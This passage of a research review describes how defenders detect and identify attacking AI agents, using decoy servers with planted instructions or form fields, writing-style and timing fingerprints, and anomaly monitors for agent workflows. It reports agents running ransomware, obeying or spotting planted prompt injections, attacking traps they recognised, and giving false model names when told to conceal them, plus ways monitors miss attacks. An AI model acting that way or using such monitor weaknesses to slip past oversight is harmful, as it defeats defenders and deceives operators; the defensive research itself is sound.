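Their data run to August 2026 and so include much newer agents. A detector trained on data from June 2025 scored 0.83 on Copilot's commits in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026, without retraining. During the dip, fewer of Copilot's commits carried its "Initial plan" line. This suggests that the detector relied on a template that became less common and then more common again as people's use of the product, or the product itself, changed. The labels name the product but not the model or version behind it, so the study can't show whether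 a new model changes the fingerprint. It also doesn't repeat Ghaleb's task of telling the agents apart.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed most of the pull requests they marked as AI slop without any comment, and closed some only because the code looked AI-generated. Horikawa and colleagues describe a media player maintainer who rejected a change that added 8,770 lines as probably AI-generated. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor replied that they had used AI only for autocompletion, and the commits contained no signature that could settle the dispute.

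## Using decoy services to identify attacking agents

A maintainer who suspects that an agent wrote a change can ask the contributor about it, but a company whose server is under attack sees only the requests that reach its machines and the commands that run on them. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) call this position "blind and passive" in *Say Shibboleth*.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that Symantec researchers set up a server that posed as an unprotected AI service. An attacking agent was looking for other people's models to run on for free, so it sent the server its complete instructions, which covered about 74 tools. Symantec learned more this way than Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned about another agent. Unit 42 could name that attacker's model (DeepSeek)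 and harness (Hermes Agent) because the attacker had accidentally left session logs and configuration files in the open.

Most attacks leave much less evidence. According to Business Standard's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape*, the security company Sysdig concluded that a language model had run a ransomware attack. It based this on plain-English explanations of the steps in the attack code, and on the attacker diagnosing a failed login and fixing the code within 31 seconds. That is good evidence of an agent, but it doesn't show which model or harness the attacker used.

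A decoy service, or honeypot, is a fake but working system that a defender sets up to attract and observe intruders. It has no real customers, so the defender doesn't have to pick an agent out of thousands of ordinary people. The defender also decides what the decoy contains and what a visitor must do to get it, and can use these choices to draw out evidence that an ordinary server would not receive.

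### The LLM Agent Honeypot

Palisade Research first described a decoy for agents in October 2024. Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up servers that accepted logins over SSH, the usual way to control a remote computer by typing commands. They planted instructions to language models in the login message, in the output of common commands and in files. One instruction asked for a made-up command followed by the name of the first US president.

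A conventional bot follows a script and can't respond to an instruction planted in the decoy. A person can, but not as quickly as an AI agent. In tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read the instruction and type. An attacker that followed a planted instruction counted as a potential agent, and one that also replied within 1.7 seconds counted as confirmed. The time limit only rules out people, because most conventional bots also reply that quickly, so the planted instruction is needed to distinguish bots from agents.

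In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. One of the eight had a median reply time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than 10 seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person who had happened to comply. By December 2025, the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones.

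That is about one potential agent per 1.2 million interactions, but the method probably misses many. It counts only agents that obey an instruction planted in the honeypot, and developers have been training their models not to obey such instructions. The honeypot's creators partly expected this, and one of them wrote in *Hunting for AI Hackers* that the planted instructions would need routine updates.

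The 1.7-second time limit is probably outdated too. In one run that Pasquini and colleagues recorded, an agent running on Kimi K3 sent most of its requests four to nine seconds apart, slow enough to be a person under that limit. But most of those requests contained a whole paragraph of new text, which no person could write in that time, so a limit that accounted for the length of the reply would work better.

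### Why planted instructions work less well now

Newer models often recognise a planted instruction and ignore it. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it leak a secret, and nobody succeeded. The assistant had been instructed not to reveal secrets or run commands because of an email, so it was better protected than an attacking agent might be.

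Pasquini and colleagues put an instruction on a decoy server asking attacking agents to report their model and harness to a particular address, and had five models attack the server 30 times in all. The agents sent 27 messages to the address, but none gave a true name. The messages were empty, contained a placeholder or repeated a false name that the instruction had supplied.

The instruction also often led agents to recognise the decoy. The researchers judged the agents' reactions in 21 of the 30 runs, leaving out those in which the agent had noticed the word "trap" in the server's hostname. In all 21, the agent identified the instruction as an attempt to manipulate it, and in 12 it also called the server a decoy or trap. One agent advised its operator to warn any other agents about the address.

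In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) found a similar drawback with decoys that use a language model to imitate a web application. Attacking agents recognised these decoys 24% of the time on average. When the researchers had the decoy's model slip instructions for the attacker into its replies, these instructions often failed and recognition rose to 50%. The average attack also shrank from 78.5 requests to 49.1, leaving the defender less to study.

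### Making the agent write to get what it wants

Reworr and two of LLMmap's creators worked on *Say Shibboleth*, named after a biblical story in which soldiers identified fugitives by how they pronounced that word. Its system, Shibboleth, requires the agent to supply informative input before the decoy releases something the agent is trying to get, rather than planting instructions for the agent to follow.

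One decoy is a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents use outside tools. It offers the keys and passwords for a set of substations. To open a session, the visitor must state which model it runs on, in a field that looks like part of the protocol. The server then requests an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback note, and releases the keys once it accepts all three. It rejects very short texts and exact repeats. To the agent, this looks like paperwork a company might well require before a change to its systems.

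When the researchers replaced the planted instruction with this requirement, they identified the agent's true model in 14 of 15 runs. No agent treated the question as hostile during the attack, but in two of nine later interviews the agent mentioned it as a reason for suspicion.

Pasquini and colleagues call each point where the attacker must supply input a gate. They define the discriminative power of a gate g as

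δ(g) = average over pairs c ≠ c′ of TV(g(A_c), g(A_c′))

A_c is an agent with configuration c, meaning a particular model in a particular harness, and g(A_c) gives the probability of each input the agent might supply. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two agents' probabilities. Suppose one agent enters the username "admin" 80% of the time and "root" 20%, and another enters them 60% and 40% of the time. The distance is half of 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.2, so a single login is weak evidence of which agent made it. If the two agents never entered the same thing, the distance would be 1. The distance for paragraphs of prose can be much closer to 1, though the defender has to learn how each model writes before using the difference.

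Nobody can calculate δ exactly for a real decoy, so the researchers estimated it by simulation. Claude Opus 5 designed each decoy, five models attacked it, and another agent tried to sort the recorded attacks by model without seeing the labels. The system also asked the attackers afterwards whether they had suspected anything, then revised the decoy and repeated the process.

### What agents say they are

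The researchers tested 15 models on three decoys that ask for a name: the MCP server, a fake change-management desk that uses Agent2Agent (A2A, a protocol for messages between agents), and a fake SSH server. An agent could declare several names in one run by trying again after a decoy refused one. The table shows the results across the runs.

| Share of runs | MCP | A2A | SSH | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
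| Agent declared its true model at some point | 88% | 91% | 84% | 89% |
| Agent declared a false model | 38% | 19% | 54% | 32% |
| Agent declared both | 28% | 15% | 52% | 25% |
| First name declared was the true one | 69% | 80% | 81% | 76% |
| Researchers' rule picked the true one | 88% | 90% | 84% | 89% |

The rule is to take the first valid name the agent gives. A valid name has the right format, refers to a real model and isn't on a list of placeholders and retired models that agents often give. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 declared six older Claude, GPT and Gemini models, all of which the server refused, before it gave its own name. The rule identified it correctly, whereas taking the first name would have misidentified it. The rule found the true name in all but one of the runs in which the agent declared it.

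Identifying an agent's model by the name it gives most often would work badly. One agent running on Grok 4.6 first called itself GPT-4o and gave the correct name only once, a few minutes later. It attempted 123 sessions under 69 different strings, including the names of four other Grok models.

A false name is weak evidence of which model gave it, because the models tend to give the same ones. Thirteen of the 15 falsely claimed to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12 claimed to be GPT-4o. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that these names are common in training data, or that developers trained some models on the output of others. However, only about 1% of declarations could cause one of the 15 models to be mistaken for another, mostly because GLM-5.3-Flash gave its name as GLM-5.3. Some false names are still useful, since seven models entered "hermes", which is the name of a harness.

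Defenders can also use declared names to identify a model they have never seen, since this requires no labelled traces. But the name is still only the agent's own claim and lacks the proof that a signed request provides.

### Matching the writing to a known model

When an agent gives no valid name, Shibboleth relies on its writing to identify it. In one session, Kimi K3 declared itself to be Gemini 1.5 Pro, a retired model. The server accepted a log entry from it about a change window, a deploy bundle and a rollback plan, and the researchers could use that text instead of the declared name.

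The classifier breaks each text into fragments of two to five characters within words. It gives a fragment more weight if the fragment is frequent in this text and rare in others. Each text xᵢ becomes a list of weights φ(xᵢ), and the average of these lists is the fingerprint f of the whole trace. To enrol a model, the researchers run a few attacks with it and average the fingerprints into a template T_m. They also calculate μ, the average over all the enrolled traces. A new trace gets the label of the model m with the highest value of

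cos(f − μ, T_m − μ), where cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 if two lists differ from the average in the same direction and −1 if they differ in opposite directions. Subtracting μ removes what all agents have in common, such as mentioning rollbacks when the form asks for a rollback note, and leaves the classifier with what is unusual about this agent.

Suppose there are only three fragments, "roll", "wind" and "team", and three enrolled models. An agent submits two texts with weights (0.6, 0.5, 0.0) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.2), so its fingerprint is their average, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1).

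| | roll | wind | team | Cosine with the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.94 |
| Model B | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.24 |
| Model C | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.71 |

Subtracting the average changes the trace to (0.2, 0.1, −0.2) and model A to (0.3, 0, −0.3). Their dot product is 0.06 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.12, and their lengths are 0.30 and about 0.42. The cosine is 0.12 / (0.30 × 0.42), or about 0.94 with unrounded lengths, and the classifier chooses model A.

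More complicated classifiers did no better on known models and worse on new ones. With this method, a defender can add a newly released model by enrolling a few of its traces, without retraining.

### How often the method is right

Pasquini and colleagues ran the test in three ways. They split the runs at random, left out one type of attack at a time (such as collecting credentials), or left out one harness at a time. The combined method uses the declared name if it is valid and the writing otherwise.

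| Decoy and test | Name only | Writing only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, random split | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| MCP, unseen type of attack | 88% | 36% | 91% |
| MCP, unseen harness | 88% | 41% | 90% |
| A2A, random split | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| A2A, unseen type of attack | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| A2A, unseen harness | 90% | 51% | 92% |

The SSH decoy collects no prose, and names alone gave 84% there.

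The combined accuracy over 15 models is 90% to 92%, but most of it comes from agents that state their own names. Analyzing their writing adds only two or three points. Used alone, writing identifies the correct model about half the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Its accuracy ranges from 21% for GLM-5.3 to 81% for Grok 4.6.

When the harness changed, accuracy from the writing fell by only three or four points, while a classifier trained on the clicks and pauses in Lugoloobi and colleagues' study failed.

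All 15 models were enrolled, so this was a closed-set test. The researchers call the method open-set because enrolling a model is easy, but they did not test whether the method can mark a model as unknown.

### Finding the harness from its time limit

A harness runs a command for the model and normally waits for the result. If the command takes too long, some harnesses kill it, while others leave it running and let the model continue. The default delay before this happens varies by harness.

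A fourth decoy, which poses as a controller for software updates, exploits this. When an agent asks it to retry a failed update, the decoy sends nothing for 150 seconds. The agent has no reason to expect a wait, so it usually leaves the default limit in place. The decoy records when the connection closes and whether other requests arrive in the meantime. A connection that closes after 30 seconds points to one harness, while a new request after 60 seconds, with the old one still open, points to another. If neither happens, this rules out every harness with a limit shorter than 150 seconds.

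The researchers took the time limits from the source code of about twenty harnesses, so the decoy can recognise a harness that has never attacked it. But a model can also set its own limit or run a command in the background, which may look the same from outside. In such cases they treat the timing as a hint rather than proof.

The decoy combines this test with others, such as whether the harness runs several commands at once, and identified the right harness in 92% of runs across four harnesses (Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code). In 44% of runs, the readings allowed only one harness, and it was always the right one. Hints decided most of the other runs. Of the six misses, three came from misleading hints and three from sessions too short to produce any reading. Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran in Claude Code, so some of the evidence for that harness may reflect the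 model's behaviour rather than the harness's.

### When agents have orders to conceal their model

Pasquini and colleagues also instructed agents running on six of the models to give a false name, and had them attack the A2A decoy. The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs. Accuracy from declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method's accuracy fell just as far, because it uses the declared name instead of the writing whenever that name is valid. Accuracy from writing alone fell only from 81% to 77%.

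The researchers then changed the rule so that a declared name counted only if they had a template for that model. This brought accuracy back to 79%. They tested the new rule only with false names for which they had no template, so it might do worse with false names for which they do have one.

The 77% may also overstate the classifier's performance. The same classifier scored 54% on this decoy when tested on all 15 models and all types of attack, while the concealment test used six models and one type of attack. The agents in the concealment test were also told to hide their names, but were not told to change how they wrote.

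Even so, a defender should keep both kinds of evidence. If the name points to one model and the writing strongly suggests another, somebody may have told the agent to hide its identity. One mismatch is weak evidence of that, though, because the writing classifier is so often wrong.

### Simulated attacks and real ones

All of Shibboleth's accuracy figures come from attacks that Pasquini and colleagues launched themselves. They ran six attacks on a decoy for each pairing of model and harness, each from a fresh Linux container. The attacks were of seven types, in five wordings. Real operators write their own instructions and may supply custom tools. The test covered few of the most capable commercial models because these often refuse to carry out attacks, and it could include Claude Opus 5 only through a special programme for security work.

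Five of the 15 models in the final test, the hardest to identify, had also attacked the decoys during the design stage. The classifier never trained on its test runs, but the decoys themselves may work better against these models than against the next generation.

A small live deployment has recorded real attacks. In one, the decoy identified the agent as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in the tests. This is encouraging, but it can't be independently checked because only the attacker knows which model and harness were used.

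Attackers may also recognise the decoy. Vero and colleagues found that agents recognised simple rule-based decoys at very high rates, often citing inconsistent replies or slow responses. These judgements can be wrong. Google's Gemini CLI flagged decoys fairly often, but it flagged real applications at a similar rate. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent called Rouxii, which identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when its prompt included clues about them and 19% of the time without them. Publishing a decoy's design therefore reduces its value, and the researchers offer their automated design process partly as a way to keep producing new decoys.

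An agent that recognises a trap may still attack it. *Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026) compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human security testers. The decisions were about described situations, not live attacks. The models took the bait 78.5% of the time and the people 37%, according to the announcement of the *Proactive Security Virtual Summit*. Models that had identified a trap in their reasoning attacked it anyway about 73% of the time. All three researchers work for Horizon3, a security company.

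Something similar happens in live attacks, though less often. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, planted fake secrets in web applications and attacked the applications with ARTEX, a framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. In 30 of 120 runs, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine. In five of those 30, its report correctly identified another item as a decoy.

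Planted secrets can also help show that two visits are connected, because anyone who uses a fake password must have got it, directly or indirectly, from the place where the defender left it. Roh and colleagues used such signs to confirm that a visitor was an attacker, then sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. ARTEX had broken into 20 of 40 real applications without this defence and broke into none with it, though only 31 of those 40 runs were valid. The attacker's requests arrived by a separate route in these experiments, so the researchers always knew which requests belonged together, whereas a public website would have to work that out.

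## Detecting abnormal behaviour without knowing the agent

Anomaly detection lets a defender notice an intruder whose model and harness nobody has recorded. The defender learns what normally happens on its own systems and looks for departures. Fingerprinting can identify only agents that resemble ones already recorded. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of security monitoring, describes anomaly detection as the only way to detect an attack that uses legitimate tools and valid credentials.

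Detecting unusual behaviour is a separate task from recognising an agent. An anomaly is any departure from the baseline beyond a set threshold, harmful or not, so an anomaly detector can flag a thief's withdrawals without any evidence that software made them. A classifier can identify the product the thief is using and still miss the theft.

### Scoring one workflow

The defender first decides whether to judge single requests, sessions or whole workflows. One request to open a customer's record looks ordinary, but a session with 400 such requests may not. A workflow that ends by sending the records to an outside address looks worse, even if each request in it is routine. Larger units reveal more, but the defender has to wait longer for them to finish.

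The defender then builds a baseline from past units that it believes were normal. Suppose a company's agent processes suppliers' invoices, and the company has logs of thousands of workflows. It can use these logs to estimate how likely each tool call is, given the calls before it. In a typical workflow the agent opens an invoice (probability 0.9), finds the matching order (0.8) and schedules the payment (0.6).

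To score a workflow, the company can add up how surprising its calls are. A call with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so a sequence of n calls scores

S = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ)

The typical workflow scores 0.15 + 0.32 + 0.74, or about 1.2 bits. In another workflow, the agent opens an invoice, finds the order and then changes the supplier's bank details. That last call follows the first two only once in 100 times, so it adds 6.6 bits and brings the sequence's score to 7.1.

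The next step is to set a threshold. If 99% of past workflows scored below 6 bits, a threshold of 6 would flag the change of bank details, along with about one normal workflow in 100. Someone then has to investigate, perhaps by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had.

The investigation is necessary because suppliers sometimes change banks. An agent that correctly records a genuine change makes the same three calls and also scores 7.1 bits, as would any legitimate task whose last step is equally rare. Raising the threshold to 8 would stop the false alarm but would also miss the fraud. An attack can also score low. If an agent pays a false invoice through the usual three calls, the workflow scores 1.2 bits, because only the recipient and the amount are wrong.

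Some behaviour is anomalous only in relation to what the user asked for. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' logs, therefore distinguishes detectors that look for explicit signals in the log from those that also use information about the agent's task.

A long workflow can also look suspicious when every call in it is ordinary. Twenty-five calls, each with probability 0.8, add up to 8 bits, more than the suspicious change of bank details. Dividing the total by the number of calls fixes this, but it can hide one bad call among many good ones. Replacing one of the 25 calls with a call of probability 0.01 raises the average only from 0.32 to 0.57 bits, whereas in the three-call workflow the rare call raises it from 0.4 to 2.4. A detector can avoid this by also checking the most surprising single call.

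### Checking the order and meaning of calls

To catch the false invoice, a detector needs a record of which circumstances normally go with each sequence of calls. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tried to learn this automatically. One of its examples is a clinic's agent that looks up a patient's symptoms, analyses the description and collects checklists from the departments it recommends.

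TraceAegis reads past normal runs from the log of a gateway, a program through which all the agent's tool calls pass. It sorts the tools into levels according to the order of the calls. In a healthcare agent, for example, the symptom lookup comes before the analysis, so the two get separate levels. The agent may contact orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order, so these share a level. TraceAegis then splits each run into short units, such as lookup, analysis, orthopaedics. For each kind of unit, a language model summarises the conditions in which it occurred, such as patients having knee or arm pain.

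TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains a unit that never appeared in the normal runs. If every unit is familiar, it checks whether the conditions hold. It can therefore flag a run in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even though the agent made its calls in a normal order.

The researchers tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on a purchasing agent for a car manufacturer, generating 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs contained new sequences, and the other half contained familiar ones with small changes to the task or to a tool's reply. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis had an F1 of 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing, compared with 0.850 and 0.842 when DeepSeek-V3 judged the runs without it. With a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis scored 0.814 and 0.739. The precision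 and accuracy figures imply that the test included 300 normal runs from each agent, and that the DeepSeek version wrongly flagged about 10 from the clinic and 21 from purchasing.

The researchers also tested TraceAegis on a system that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. The company's testers staged 140 disruptions to its workflow, and TraceAegis caught 132. In one, a file in a public code repository contained hidden instructions that led the agent to write its report before verifying its findings. The researchers don't report how many normal runs TraceAegis flagged. All three agents follow fairly fixed procedures. A personal assistant that books a flight one day and edits a spreadsheet the next would produce fewer repeated units for TraceAegis to learn from.

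The normal order is harder to establish when several agents share the work. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents a multi-agent system as a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and messages and tool calls as edges. Before the system runs, a language model uses the agents' instructions and permissions to predict normal behaviour and likely attack paths, and security staff correct its predictions. While the system runs, other language models check whether each agent is keeping to its role and whether any message contains planted instructions. SentinelAgent also compares the path through the graph with its library of attack paths.

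One case study was an email assistant in which one agent sorts incoming mail, another summarises it and a third replies. A crafted email made the replying agent send false information in the user's name. The attack took the same path as a legitimate automatic reply, so SentinelAgent had to look at the content of the messages and the recipient's address. The other case study was Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft, which received malicious code inside a request for a summary. SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both systems, but the researchers had staged them and had mapped the likely attack paths in advance. They report no error rates, so the results don't show how often SentinelAgent would miss an attack or flag a normal run.

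### Learning from deliberately spoiled plans

A neural network can learn what a sensible plan looks like without anyone listing the possible attacks. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small one on 5,752 normal plans from two public collections. The network reads the steps in order and compresses them into 128 numbers. It learns to do two things at once, which the training formula adds together:

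L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

The contrastive part trains the network to place a plan close to its own task and far from other tasks. The reconstruction part trains it to rebuild the steps from the 128 numbers. A plan can then stand out because it doesn't suit the task or because the network rebuilds it poorly. Training on both parts gave an F1 of 0.92 on the validation data, compared with 0.82 for the contrastive part alone and 0.75 for reconstruction alone. Simpler methods that averaged the steps of a plan reached at most 0.69, because an average can hide one surprising call.

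To make abnormal plans, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three unsuitable steps into normal ones, such as a search for new apps in a plan for dealing with a customer's roaming charges. Trajectory Guard had an F1 of 0.88 on plans from one collection and 0.94 on those from the other. These scores mainly measure how well it finds the kind of mistake GPT-5 invents, and Advani acknowledges the risk of circularity.

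On two outside collections of failed runs, Trajectory Guard caught 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failures in multi-agent systems. Neither collection included normal runs, so these tests could not measure false positives. Trajectory Guard's main advantage is speed, at 32 milliseconds per plan compared with 557 to 735 for commercial language models. One of those models, Gemini Flash 1.5, was slightly more accurate, with an F1 of 0.95 on the plans GPT-5 had altered. Trajectory Guard's F1 fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of 11 or more, probably because it compresses every plan, whatever its length, into 128 numbers.

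When an alarm covers a whole run, someone still has to find out what went wrong. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to identify the first faulty step so that the agent could return to it instead of starting again. They altered one step in each of 31,742 good runs and had a language model continue from there. Some of the resulting runs failed, some wasted effort, and some carried on when the task was finished or impossible. Many of these anomalies are harmless, such as an agent cleaning something it has already cleaned.

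TrajAD separated normal from abnormal runs with a macro F1 of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model before training. It also gave the position of the faulty step and correctly quoted or described it 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.5% before training. The researchers required the description because models could score about 71.5% on position alone, often without finding the actual fault. When trained without tasks set in simulated physical environments and then tested on them, TrajAD had a macro F1 of 83.1% but correctly located only 38.3% of the faults. It apparently detects faults in an unfamiliar setting more reliably than it locates them.

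### New tools and new data

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations, including those of all four detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in the mixed test sets. Most organisations would see a far lower share, so more of their alerts would be false alarms than the test results suggest. Six of the eleven evaluations didn't test the detector on a second source of data.

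The researchers then ran their own tests on two collections of agents' tool calls. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic runs, some of which an attacker hijacked by planting instructions in text the agent read. AgentDojo contains recorded runs of GPT, Claude and Gemini models. On AgentDrift, a detector that used the order of the tool calls had an AUROC of 0.936 when all the tools had appeared in its training data, but only 0.64 to 0.74 on subject areas where every tool was new to it. A simpler detector, which used features such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' replies, had an AUROC of 0.830 with familiar tools and about the same with new ones.

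Organisations keep adding tools, so a detector that is trained once and left running will encounter tools it has not seen. Detectors that relied on tool names lost their advantage when about half of the tools were unfamiliar. Hiding some tool names during training helped the order-reading detector, which then scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the new areas.

The five detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo, scoring between 0.47 and 0.52. The same designs scored 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, but some of the high scores probably came from how the data were made. Five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and in none of the normal ones, so a detector could succeed by recognising the phrases.

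AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did better, without being trained on either collection. It gives a language model the user's original request and a record of the agent's actions, and asks whether the newest step serves some purpose other than the user's. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.93 with both Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, though this may be inflated because Meta had evaluated the monitor on AgentDojo. On AgentDrift, the scores were 0.86 and 0.82, respectively. The results still suggest that the user's request is one of the most useful inputs a monitor can have.

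### What an outside organisation can see

An agent's operator can record the user's request, but a website the agent visits normally can't. The four detectors differ in how much information they need.

| Detector | What it needs to see | Source of the abnormal runs | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Inputs, outputs and order of the tool calls | Generated by the researchers, plus staged attacks in a company | F1 up to 0.965; caught 132 of 140 staged disruptions |
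| Trajectory Guard | The user's task and the steps of the plan | Normal plans altered by GPT-5, plus two collections of failures | F1 of 0.88 and 0.94; recall of 0.86 and 0.92 on the failures |
| TrajAD | The task, the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results | Good runs altered at one step and continued by a language model | Macro F1 of 0.818; located 53.8% of faults |
| SentinelAgent | Messages, tool calls, instructions and permissions of every agent | Staged attacks in two case studies | Detected the staged attacks; no error rates |

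TraceAegis needs the least information because it can work without the agent's prompts and reasoning, but the gateway it reads belongs to the agent's operator. In the clinic example, the ear, nose and throat department's server would receive an ordinary request for its checklist, with nothing to show that the patient had a sore foot.

A bank could apply the same kind of scoring to its own records, such as the order in which a visitor opens pages, adds a payee and makes a transfer, but it would see only the steps taken in its own systems. If an agent read a fraudulent email and then paid the fraudster, the bank would see at most a normal login and an unusual payment.

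### Visitors without a history

When an assistant logs in to a customer's bank account, the bank can compare its transfers with a baseline of those the customer has made before. An online shop that lets people browse without an account often has no such baseline.

A first-time visitor has no history, so the shop can only compare it with other visitors. Some of those glance at one product and others compare 200, so few newcomers will look unusual. The shop could put tight limits on all newcomers, but that would inconvenience every honest one. It also can't rely on learning more over time, because a visitor that returns under a new name or address is a newcomer again, and any earlier suspicion no longer counts against it.

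Fingerprints don't solve this, because if 5,000 people use the same assistant, a baseline for its fingerprint mixes all their habits. The shop might notice a change in the assistant's overall behaviour, for example after an update, but would struggle to notice one person misusing it.

Even a visitor with a long history can mislead a detector. People's habits change, so a defender has to keep updating the baseline of normal behaviour, and an intruder's behaviour can become part of that baseline if it changes gradually. An intruder who was already there when the defender built the baseline may never stand out.

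Defenders also cannot combine weak evidence about an agent that has no stable identity. In simulations reported in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, detectors of unusual behaviour raised far too many alerts when each worked alone. The same signals became precise when the system gave more weight to rare ones and added them up for each person, device or service, and across linked identities. If an agent appears under ten unrelated names, each name collects only part of the evidence.

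The evidence can also be spread over several organisations. Suppose 40 companies each flag any visitor that sends more than 100 requests in an hour. An agent that sends 25 requests to each company in an hour makes 1,000 in total but stays under every company's limit. Lowering the limit to 20 would catch the agent, but probably many customers too. The companies could find the total only if they shared records and could tell that the 40 visitors were the same agent. Even then, 1,000 requests would not prove bad intent, because an assistant comparing car insurance prices might contact 40 insurers in the same way.

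One alternative is to set a baseline for the thing visitors act on. A bank might find that no more than three customers normally add the same new payee in a day. If 60 add the same one in an afternoon, the bank can hold the payments while it investigates. This approach works without identifying the visitors, but only when many actions converge on one target.

### Unregistered agents inside an organisation

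An employer can keep a list of approved agents and investigate any other agent on its systems, even one that behaves normally. Finding every unlisted agent is difficult. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 82% of organisations said they had discovered previously unknown AI agents in the past year, and 41% said this had happened more than once. These agents turned up most often in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%).

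The alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells a product that discovers AI agents in companies, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, so it had an interest in a high number. The press release's headline says 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but respondents reported agents they had already found. The remaining 18% may have had none or may not have looked.

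The release also contrasts the 82% with the 68% of organisations that were highly confident they could see their agents, so at least half must have given both answers. The two answers can be consistent, because a company that has just found its hidden agents has some reason to feel more confident. But a separate survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026), found that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's, which makes the confidence harder to justify.

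Unusual behaviour is a poor guide to unapproved agents on a developer's computer, because a normal script can behave in the same way. *Detecting Shadow AI*, by Canale and Soulis, illustrates this with a "behavioural twin". The example starts with a small agent that contacts a language model over the internet and runs commands. Replacing the model's address with that of an ordinary software service turns the agent into a normal script whose commands, timing and connections look the same. A detector that considers only behaviour therefore has to flag both or neither.

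Canale and Soulis therefore built Agent Detector, a free Windows program that also checks which service a process connects to. It has a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for the addresses of language-model services. It combines this with other evidence, such as whether the process has opened a command line and which settings files and software are on the computer.

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one computer with 12 artificial agents, three behavioural twins and six other harmless workloads, and ran the test five times. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged all three twins and an ordinary installation of a software package, whereas Agent Detector flagged none of the nine harmless workloads. It found ten of the agents in every run and the other two in three of the five runs. But Canale and Soulis had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same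 test, so it might do less well on unfamiliar programs. The artificial agents also made no real use of a language model. They contacted real services with an invalid key and ran harmless commands at regular intervals.

How much evidence an agent leaves depends largely on whether it is a commercial product. Claude Code, installed on the test computer, left six kinds of evidence, including its program files, settings and a record of recent use. A home-made Python agent left two kinds, a connection to the model's service and a command line. This suggests that a company's list of installed software will miss many agents in scripts and internal automation, where, according to the survey, they most often turn up.

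Agent Detector scans once an hour, so it can miss an agent that runs for a few seconds, and only about a third of its scans detected an agent that worked on and off. It also missed an agent inside a Linux environment on the Windows computer and one that connected through an intermediary missing from the catalogue. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything. Canale and Soulis expect most unapproved agents to come from well-meaning employees trying to get their work done.

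## Deciding how far to trust a match

An employer that finds an unlisted agent on one of its computers can inspect the program and ask whoever installed it. A bank that gets an alert about a session can rarely do either before the money leaves. It has to act on the alert, so it needs to know how often its alerts are right.

### Rare agents and false alarms

Suppose the bank receives a million sessions, 0.5% of them from agents. Its detector has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, which sounds excellent. It flags 4,950 of the 5,000 agent sessions, but it also flags 9,950 of the 995,000 human ones. Only 4,950 of the 14,900 flags, or 33%, are right. Bayes' rule, which combines the result of a test with how common the condition was beforehand, gives the same answer:

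P(agent | flag) = (recall × share of agents) / (recall × share of agents + false positive rate × share of people)

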